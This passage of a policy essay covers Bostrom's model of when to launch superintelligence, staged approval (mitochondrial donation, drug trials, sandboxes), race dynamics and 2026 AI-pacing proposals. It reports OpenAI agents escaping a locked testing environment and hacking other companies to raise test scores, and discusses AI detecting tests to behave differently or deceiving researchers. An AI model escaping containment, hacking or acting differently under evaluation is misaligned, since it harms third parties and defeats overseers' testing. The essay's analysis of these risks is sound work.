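Even the 33% limit is too high if a restricted AI is available, because it is based on a comparison with having no advanced AI at all. If a restricted AI could add the same 20 years at a risk of 1%, nobody would have reason to accept a 33% risk for them. However, the prospect of 1,400 years would still justify a risk of up to about 96%, because 60 years, like 40, is a small fraction of 1,400.

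### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows a launch at any time, while safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 19%. Another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

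The best delay depends on the initial risk and on how fast research reduces it:

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

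Waits are short when research is very fast, because it soon finishes most of the job, and when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Some of these results are fragile. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait for an initial risk of 50% and a yearly cut of 1% rises from zero to 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. Bostrom finds the broad pattern robust, and it mostly is when research is fast. When research is slow, the recommended wait can change by decades depending on how much people are assumed to care about the distant future.

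A more realistic version divides the wait into the time before a capable system exists and a pause before its full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then more slowly. The best pause is about nine months if the risk was 20% at the start of the five years, 1.3 years if it was 50%, and five years if it was 95%.

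If people could also choose when the capable system arrives, their best choice in the model would be to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, at an initial risk of either 20% or 50%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice is sensible only if researchers can learn quickly from a finished system without losing control of it. If the system could deceive them or escape during testing, the burst of safety progress might be much smaller and the years before the system arrives more valuable.

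Bostrom also models tests that a system passes or fails, with the chance of failure equal to its true risk. People then launch earlier when tests go well and later when they don't. In a scenario with faster safety progress before the system arrives, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

The right delay also differs from person to person. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is 13%, but someone with six years left should accept 61%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry, and that giving their interests extra weight would make the best launch date earlier.

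Taking familiar gains first would change how long people should wait. If a restricted AI raised average remaining life from 40 to 60 years, people facing an initial risk of 50% should wait 12.7 years instead of 9.4. Bostrom gives a more extreme example in which medicine soon cuts age-related decline by 90%, within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of dying as waiting less than ten years does now. Familiar medicine can therefore allow more time for safety research, although Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, since treatments need long trials and then take time to reach people.

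### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving out future generations, counting people's wellbeing while mostly ignoring their other preferences, and saying nothing about consent. Häggström, who considers Bostrom one of his main influences on AI, thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He suspects most people would be baffled to hear that living to 1,000 was worth even a 1% risk of everyone being killed.

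Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want "to live in a world which they understand", which is close to wanting familiar conditions. Bostrom replied that AI could explain the world better and perhaps improve people's minds, and that most people already don't understand the devices they use. That is true, but a person who doesn't know how a phone works still knows what a job or a marriage is. A superintelligent tutor might not give people that kind of understanding of a society without jobs or marriages.

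Another commenter said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tenuous hope of immortality. That is slightly too strong, because under the model a gamble with less than about a 3% chance of success isn't worth taking. But the model does imply that medieval Europeans should have drunk an elixir that had a 5% chance of working and would otherwise have killed everyone.

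A reader who defended the paper's focus pointed out that most people care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the most straightforward way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. This makes Bostrom's focus on existing people less eccentric than his critics suggest, though people who care less about the future may still care whether humanity has one.

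The model has a problem even for someone who cares only about the living. Bostrom notes that the risk can also stand for the share of people a launch would kill. Suppose a launch is certain to kill 96 of every 100 people and let the other four live for 1,400 years each. The survivors would have 5,600 years between them, more than the 4,000 that all 100 would otherwise have had. Launching is therefore the better choice under the simple model, but almost nobody would accept that trade.

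Bostrom answers that the paper examines only one perspective. He doesn't argue that it is the correct one, and suggests it could be one of several within a more plausible moral view. Häggström calls this disclaimer "a kind of deniability clause". It seems reasonable to study one view at a time, and Bostrom says clearly that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But in his conclusion he also says, without that qualification, that the appropriate analogy is surgery for a fatal condition rather than Russian roulette. A patient can refuse surgery, but people who objected to superintelligence would have to face its risks along with everyone else.

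### Who ends the wait

Bostrom worries that a brief pause could become a permanent ban without anyone intending it. He compares this to someone who decides to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, people may decide that it is too soon. Leaders may also tend to be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and by then new leaders will be in the same position.

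Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant power or an international body could keep postponing the decision. This is a problem because such a body would also be best able to make everyone wait. The controls needed to enforce a pause could also push society towards totalitarianism.

According to the EA Forum's entry on the long reflection, critics similarly object that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global government and human enhancement, which people were supposed to settle during the reflection. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker, 2020) also questions whether anyone could sustain the reflection for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment.

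The earlier formula gives a rough idea of how stable the wait must be. Someone who thinks familiar conditions offer 1% of the achievable value needs q to stay above about 76%. If humanity has a 1% chance each year of permanently losing its ability to achieve the rest, the wait can last only about 28 years. At 0.1% a year, it can last about 280 years. A wait of 10,000 years requires a yearly risk below about one in 36,000, and no human institution has shown itself to be that stable.

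So even people who could spare 10,000 years have a strong reason to keep the wait much shorter. But a shorter wait gives humanity less time to correct the flaws that Dai describes. One compromise is a restriction that expires on a fixed date unless people renew it. Those who want to keep the restriction then have to make the case for it, but renewal can become routine, as it has for the law governing Britain's armed forces, which Parliament must renew every five years.

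### Gains that change the people deciding

A commenter on Dai's post suggested starting with changes that nearly everyone finds acceptable, such as ending poverty, reversing climate change and replacing factory-farmed meat with equally tasty plants, but wondered whether the last example qualified. The commenter also pointed out that the result of reflection can depend on the order in which people learn things, because each thing they learn affects how they understand the next.

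Familiar gains would influence people at least as much. South Koreans got richer and had far fewer children, and they now judge family life as members of a society that growth helped create. New values have often spread as one generation replaced another, and longer healthy lives would slow that process. If people also relied on AI for teaching and advice during the wait, a few systems could influence what almost everyone thinks should come next.

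Familiar gains influence how people reflect on their values, but so do poverty and disease. A parent whose child has malaria has little time for moral philosophy. The influence of these gains is a better reason to deliver them in ways that preserve different views and real choices than to withhold them. For example, communities could choose their own schools and advisers.

Some gains would also require a decision before the wait was over. If an AI slowed aging, its makers couldn't spend a thousand years deciding whether it should keep treating a healthy 122-year-old, because stopping would also be irreversible for the patient.

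### Mistakes that a long pause could keep

Deferring radical change can do permanent harm even if nobody takes a dramatic step. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, argue that values, institutions and the distribution of power can become locked in, which could substantially affect the long-term future. If a few companies or governments controlled AI when a pause began, they might use the wait to make their position permanent. The pause would then hold back radical technology but leave future generations less free to choose it.

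The commenter on Dai's post tentatively proposed tying later change to the values people held in 2026, to protect against some future ideology taking over. But the commenter admitted that if earlier civilizations had done the same, they would probably have locked in the duty of wives to obey their husbands.

People in a quieter world might also be worse at noticing their mistakes. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Stocker similarly suggests that moral philosophy may have to respond to real situations. The history of abolition supports this, since rebellions and court cases did much to end slavery after reflection alone had failed to. In a discussion of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader replied that people seem well adapted to a static life because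 most of human history was extremely static. That reader may be right, but those static societies were also very slow to give up slavery.

Delay would prolong the harm to victims of present mistakes. If factory farming continued through a century of reflection, trillions of animals could suffer before people decided whether it was wrong. Ending it would not require a new kind of mind or another planet, so a sensible plan to defer radical change would let people end it as soon as they were persuaded it was wrong.

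If everyone dies by 120, nobody can learn what it is like to be 150, however long people debate it. If a pause forbids every unfamiliar kind of life, people will end it without the experience they need to decide what comes next.

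## Mitochondrial donation, drug trials and sandboxes: approving novel outcomes in stages

People could gain that experience during a pause if the rules allowed exceptions, starting with a few volunteers who had strong reasons to want them. Britain did something like this with mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF in which a baby inherits DNA from three people. British law once banned the procedure and now allows it, but doctors need permission for each patient.

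### Eight children in Newcastle

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have their own DNA, which contains 37 of a person's roughly 20,000 genes. Children inherit it only from their mothers. Faults in it cause disease in about one child in 5,000, and the worst cases are fatal. Some women have a fault in every copy and pass it on to all their children.

Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, describe how doctors in Newcastle get around this:

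1. They fertilize the mother's eggs and a donor's eggs, usually with the father's sperm.
2. Eight to 13 hours later, each fertilized egg contains two small packets of DNA, one from the egg and one from the sperm. The doctors remove both packets from the donor's egg.
3. They move the two packets from the mother's egg into the emptied donor egg.
4. They let the embryo grow for five or six days and then place it in the mother's womb.

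A child born through mitochondrial donation gets nearly all its genes from its parents and nearly all its mitochondria from the donor. A girl born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, so this is a germline change, though doctors don't edit any genes.

Parliament loosened the ban in steps. In 2008 it gave itself the power to later make an exception for mitochondrial disease, according to *Research into Policy*, a history of the law. A panel of experts reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and Parallel Parliament (2015) records a minister's assurance that the panel's members had no commercial interest in the result. An independent ethics council published a review in 2012. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), then consulted the public and reported general support. Most respondents to a government consultation in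 2014 opposed the change, but people who answer consultations are rarely typical of the public.

That September, an MP objected that some experiments the panel had called "critical" hadn't even started by June, according to Parallel Parliament (2014). The House of Commons approved the exception in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128, as BioNews' *MPs vote overwhelmingly in favour of mitochondrial donation* reported. But treatment couldn't begin until the HFEA was satisfied. The HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review, which recommended cautious use in 2016, and licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017. It was sensible for Parliament to decide whether the procedure was acceptable and leave the regulator to decide when it was safe enough to try. *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation* answers the charge of haste by pointing to nearly 18 years of debate.

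An HFEA committee decides on each patient, and accepts only people at very high risk of passing on serious disease who have no other way to have a healthy child of their own. The HFEA reports that the committee had approved 35 patients by July 1, 2025. It doesn't seem to have turned anyone down, perhaps because the clinic was careful about whom it put forward. Where it could, the clinic used embryo testing, an older method that selects the mother's least affected embryos. Hyslop and colleagues report 18 births from embryo testing and eight from mitochondrial donation.

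*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight children were healthy at birth and developing normally. Blood tests detected none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of them. In the other three, 5% to 16% of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty, well below the level likely to cause disease. One child had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped by itself.

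Nobody can tell whether the procedure caused either problem. IVF itself is associated with more heart defects, and the first child's mother had extremely high blood fats during pregnancy. Eight children is also a very small sample. If the procedure seriously harmed three children in ten, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the first eight would be seriously harmed.

The mother's mitochondrial DNA may also come back. When researchers grew stem cells from embryos made this way, her mitochondrial DNA completely replaced the donor's in about a fifth of the cell lines, and they don't know why. *Revisiting the promise and pitfalls of mitochondrial replacement therapies* (Costa-Borges and Wells, 2026) says that recent data still raise questions about how reliably the technique prevents disease. Two of the three children with detectable faulty DNA are girls, who could pass it on.

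Doctors are still following the British children closely, but other countries have been less careful. According to BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation*, clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine advertise the procedure to women without mitochondrial disease as a way to rejuvenate older eggs. No controlled trial has shown that it works for this.

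An outcome-conservative AI could work under rules like Britain's. It could study and propose an unfamiliar change, but people would have to pass a law allowing the exception, get advice from experts with no stake in the answer, and approve each of the first cases separately. They would start with people whom nothing familiar can help, because those people have the most to gain. The obvious drawback is that this process is slow. Britain's program had produced eight children seventeen years after Parliament gave itself the power to make an exception.

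### How drug trials narrow the field

Drug trials are a faster way to go from a few people to millions. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated how many drugs passed each stage between 2011 and 2020. Its rates imply the last column of this table:

| Stage | Main question | Usual number of people | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | 520 |
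| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | 150 |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | 300 to 3,000 | 87 |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No new patients | 79 |

About 92% of the drugs failed, although each had looked promising enough in the laboratory for a company to spend millions on it. The trial of partial reprogramming in patients' eyes is still in phase 1. AI might choose better candidates, but they would need to be far better before anyone could reasonably skip the trials.

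Nearly half of the drugs drop out after no more than about 100 people have taken each one, so most mistakes affect few people. But even phase 3 trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug that kills one user in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that nobody in the trial dies of it. If a million people then take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them.

Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval, a stage researchers often call phase 4. Doctors report suspected side effects, and companies may have to run further studies. This monitoring eventually worked for the painkiller Vioxx, but it took a long time for such a popular drug. Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and about 80 million people took it. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial found that long-term users had roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people taking a placebo.

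### Sandboxes for finance and AI

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with real customers and before it has met every rule that normally applies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016. A firm might offer a payment app to a few hundred people, with a cap on what they can spend and a plan to compensate them if it fails.

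In its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), the authority said that it had accepted 50 of the first 146 applications and that 41 firms had gone on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round continued towards a wider launch, which is far higher than the 8% of drugs that reach the market. The test is probably much easier to pass, since a firm doesn't have to prove that its product leaves customers better off.

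The best evidence on the sandbox's effects is about fundraising. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, compared with firms that hadn't entered, and that their chance of raising any rose by half. Investors evidently found supervised firms more attractive. The study doesn't show whether customers benefited.

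The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires every member country to have at least one AI sandbox. Companies can develop and test a system there under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*. The original deadline was August 2, 2026. A year earlier, only Spain had a working sandbox, and 16 countries hadn't announced any plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. The EU has since moved the deadline to August 2, 2027, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

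Even a complete set of sandboxes wouldn't do much to control unfamiliar outcomes, because companies don't have to use them. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) lists their aims as greater legal certainty, shared learning, competitiveness and quicker access to the market. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) noted that draft rules would also have officials judge whether a project was economically viable, a criterion the AI Act doesn't mention. Sandboxes are a reasonable way to help companies follow the law, but an outcome-conservative AI needs something closer to the HFEA's committee, which can refuse approval.

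Testing an AI is also harder than testing a drug, because an AI might detect the test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. A capable AI might do something similar without anyone having programmed it to.

### A caution setting that adjusts itself

Regulators often tighten rules after an accident and relax them after years without one. Lekeufack and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a mathematical version of this habit, which they tried in simulations of robot navigation, stock trading and manufacturing. If a higher setting means more caution, the rule is

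new setting = old setting + g × (h − a)

where h is the harm done by the latest decision, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst, a is the average harm that people will tolerate, and g is how strongly the setting reacts. With a at 0.1, g at 1 and a starting setting of 2, five decisions might go like this:

| Decision | Setting | Harm | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
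| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.5 |

One harmful decision raises the setting by 0.9, and nine harmless ones undo that. If the setting stays level in the long run, one decision in ten must have been harmful, which is the tolerated average.

The guarantee comes from adding up all the changes. After T decisions,

average harm = a + (final setting − first setting) / (g × T)

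The last term shrinks towards zero if the setting has an upper limit. To ensure that it does, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that enough caution makes the system safe. In the simplest case, the AI does no harm once the setting reaches some level, say 5, perhaps because it then does nothing. The setting rises only when it is below 5, and by at most 0.9 at a time, so it can't go above 5.9. The average harm is therefore at most 0.1 + 3.9/T, which is 0.139 after 100 decisions and about 0.104 after 1,000. This limit holds even if an opponent chooses the situations the AI faces.

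Overman and Bayati used the same rule to tune their penalty, and such tuning recovered part of the performance that constant caution gave up.

However, the guarantee covers only the average over many decisions, so it doesn't protect against a single irreversible error. If the third decision in the table had killed everyone, the rule would still have raised the setting to 2.7. Lowering the tolerated harm to zero wouldn't fix this. The setting would then never fall, but it could still take three harmful decisions to get from 2 to 5. Ruling out the first of them requires starting at 5, where an AI that tolerated no harm would stay forever, doing nothing new.

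The rule also depends on seeing harm soon after it happens. If an AI makes one decision a month and the harm takes 20 years to appear, the setting could fall 240 times before it first rises. The rule works well for frequent small decisions with quick results, such as reversible software edits.

### What trials can't test

In a phase 3 trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and compare them with others who don't get it. If AI changed the whole world at once, there would be no unchanged world to compare it with. Comparing countries is a poor substitute for a trial. The post-communist countries privatized at very different speeds, but researchers have still argued for years about whether fast privatization killed people.

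It helps to introduce a change in some places before others and to choose those places at random. The first malaria vaccine is an example. In a trial of about 15,000 children in seven African countries, it prevented about a third of malaria cases in those who got four doses. But vaccinated children had more meningitis, and vaccinated girls died more often than other girls. Researchers couldn't explain either result. European regulators supported the vaccine in 2015, but WHO asked for a larger pilot first. In 2019, Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began vaccinating in randomly chosen areas. The pilot found no sign of either danger, and WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021. The final results showed about 13% fewer deaths among children old enough to receive it.

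WHO had good reasons to be cautious, but malaria killed more than 400,000 young children in each of the years between. The vaccine would have saved only some of them, and there wouldn't have been enough doses for everyone, but many probably died because of the wait.

Approval bodies are tempted to wait too long because they can identify the patients a bad drug harmed but not those an unapproved drug would have saved. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict drug trials should be to minimize the total harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. They found that the best figure was 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. Since the usual standard was much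 too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, a body that approves unfamiliar changes should accept more risk when the people affected have little to lose.

Some complaints about delay have weaker evidence than others. Macintosh (2026) argues in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* that legal barriers in the United States harm infertile patients by keeping the procedure from them. But the studies in infertile women are small and lack control groups, so nobody knows how much the procedure would help these patients.

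A change can also be safe for a hundred people but transform society when billions adopt it. An ultrasound scan is harmless, and one couple who use it to make sure they have a son affect hardly anyone else, so no trial of ultrasound on pregnant women would have revealed a problem. But by 2010 so many Chinese couples had used scans this way that about 118 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a natural figure of about 105.

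Researchers can sometimes detect such effects by varying how many people in each place get something new. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, a study of a French program that helped educated young people find work. In each of 235 areas, they randomly set the share of eligible job seekers offered help, from none to all. People in the program found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of nearby job seekers who weren't in it. An ordinary trial would have compared those two groups and made the program look better than it was.

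This is the most useful design to borrow from existing trials. But a town where AI does all the work can still buy from, sell to and tax an outside world where people earn wages, so its results may be a poor guide to what would happen without that world.

Trials can also end before some harms appear, as happened with DES, which harmed the daughters of women who took it. In 2022 José Antonio Enríquez and colleagues reported that mice with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA seemed healthy when young but developed heart and muscle problems as adults. Nobody knows whether this applies to the children in Newcastle, several of whom have mitochondrial DNA from both their mother and the donor.

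The number of changes would be a problem too. If AI produced 100 new treatments and institutions in a few years, there would be 4,950 pairs that might interact badly, and most trials test one thing at a time.

### Which changes people could approve in stages

Staged approval works best when a change affects mainly the person who chooses it, shows its effects within a few years, and stays where people put it. By that standard, the changes considered so far differ a lot:

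| Change | Could people approve it in stages? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria drugs and vaccines | Yes | Deaths during the wait |
| Cash for the extremely poor | Yes | Effects may differ at national scale |
| More healthy years, up to about 120 | Yes | Trials take many years |
| The pill against grief | Yes, with a few volunteers | Users can't judge it impartially |
| A gene drive against mosquitoes | Only up to the first open release | It may spread beyond the test site |
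| AI doing most paid work | Partly, town by town | A town isn't a whole economy |
| A lifespan of 150, or no aging | Only the safety of the treatment | Effects on society appear decades later |
| Large numbers of digital minds | Not yet | Nobody knows how to tell whether they are suffering |
| Settling other galaxies | No | Nobody can call the settlers back |
| Abolishing slavery | No, and people shouldn't have to | Each stage leaves people enslaved |

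Target Malaria's plan to release mosquitoes without a gene drive first was a reasonable way to begin. Researchers could learn how far the insects travel and whether neighbors accept the work. But because mosquitoes cross borders, the first release with a drive would be a decision for the whole region unless someone could reliably confine the drive.

A series of small approvals for life-extending treatments could lead to a society of 150-year-olds that nobody had chosen. Capping the number of users would keep that choice open for a while. But it would also mean letting a few thousand people have the treatment while everyone else aged and died, and few governments could keep that up for long.

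Staged approval doesn't fit abolition at all, because it assumes that waiting is safe. That is roughly true for a healthy person considering a new drug, but it was false for anyone enslaved in 1750. When people ask to be freed from a wrong that others are doing to them, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to continue it. Pennsylvania abolished slavery in stages, and its 1780 law freed nobody who was already enslaved. The law let owners keep the children of enslaved women in service until they were 28, and the 1840 census still listed enslaved people in the state.

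## The 2026 pacing proposals: whether restricted AI can survive competition

A country that requires staged approval for AI can't make other countries require it too. Women can already travel to clinics that sell mitochondrial donation without Britain's checks. Competition could weaken a restriction on AI far more than one on mitochondrial donation, because a developer or country whose AI doesn't pursue unfamiliar outcomes may lose money, customers or military power to one whose AI does.

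The break-even formula can show when it makes sense to hold back alone. Suppose a careful developer's restricted AI delivers 90% of the achievable value at a 1% risk of catastrophe, for an expected value of 0.89. Its unrestricted AI would have a 25% risk, for an expected value of 0.75. If it chooses the restricted AI, there is a chance k that a reckless rival overtakes it with an unrestricted AI whose risk is 40%, for an expected value of 0.60. Restriction is then the better choice only if

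0.89 × (1 − k) + 0.60 × k > 0.75, which means k < 48%

Companies that fear AI but build it anyway often argue similarly. Amodei, for example, warns that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian governments.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

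Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

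Here that gives s = 1, so both teams take every precaution. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning and therefore less to lose by cutting corners. The safety level falls to 0.4, and the risk of disaster rises to 60%.

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
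| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can also see how close the next team is. When e is 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead will choose a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the second team would benefit from cutting its own precautions to overtake.

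Reducing enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the two-team risks from 33% to 19% and from 42% to 23%. Extra rivals usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because the winner of a crowded race is then probably a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

For outcome-conservative AI, the most important parameter is µ. When µ is large, a team gains little from cutting corners compared with what it gains from skill, and the risk falls in every version of the model. By analogy, developers should find a restriction easy to keep if breaking it would gain them little. The model's percentages aren't forecasts, because it leaves out laws and binding agreements and assumes a single race that one team wins outright. Real companies release one AI system after another and can change course when they see a rival's mistakes.

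### Losing influence without a disaster

Competition could also lead to a future people never wanted, even if no team causes a disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society through existing trends and incentives, without hostile AI or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, a company that keeps its human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that waits for its ministers to deliberate may fall behind one that acts immediately on an AI's advice. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they could leave companies and governments with no need for people and little reason to look after them.

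*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is fair, since people who saw their influence shrinking might vote or strike to stop it while they still could. But they would have to notice early and act together, and a country that slowed down would still have to compete with its rivals.

Restricting each AI separately might not prevent this drift, because each step is ordinary. Replacing an accountant with cheaper software is familiar, and an AI that judged one replacement at a time would have no reason to ask permission. The result becomes unfamiliar only when nearly everyone has made the same replacement.

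### The calls to slow down

In 2026 the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own race. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. The letter did not itself impose any restrictions. OpenAI endorsed it, saying in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) that AI development may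 one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development now. He feared that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and that a more capable group of agents like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

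On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on self-improvement and on the most advanced AI generally. He still opposes a complete pause. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

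How much a waiting period slows development depends on how quickly AI can build its successor. If each new model had to wait 90 days before helping with the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, even if the work took only a day. With a 14-day wait, the maximum would be about 24. Either wait would slow development much less if each generation took many months anyway, especially since researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

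Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between this and Amodei's recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the wait may grow. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which it says helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost". So companies can hold back alone for a few weeks, but this is weak evidence that they could do so for years.

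### Limits on intelligence

On the same day as Amodei's outline, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

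They suggest measuring AI by its perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that gave every word that actually came next a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He argued that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as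 a target.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates the size of the loophole. On a broad index of capability, downloadable models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, particularly since companies would look harder for other improvements under a cap.

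Publishing these figures could also make the race worse. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that it gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the race model, knowing where rivals stand makes disaster more likely. But companies also need this knowledge to check whether everyone is keeping to a limit, so publishing makes much more sense if a binding agreement follows.

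| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet, but it would prepare ways to slow AI development | Governments, if they chose to |
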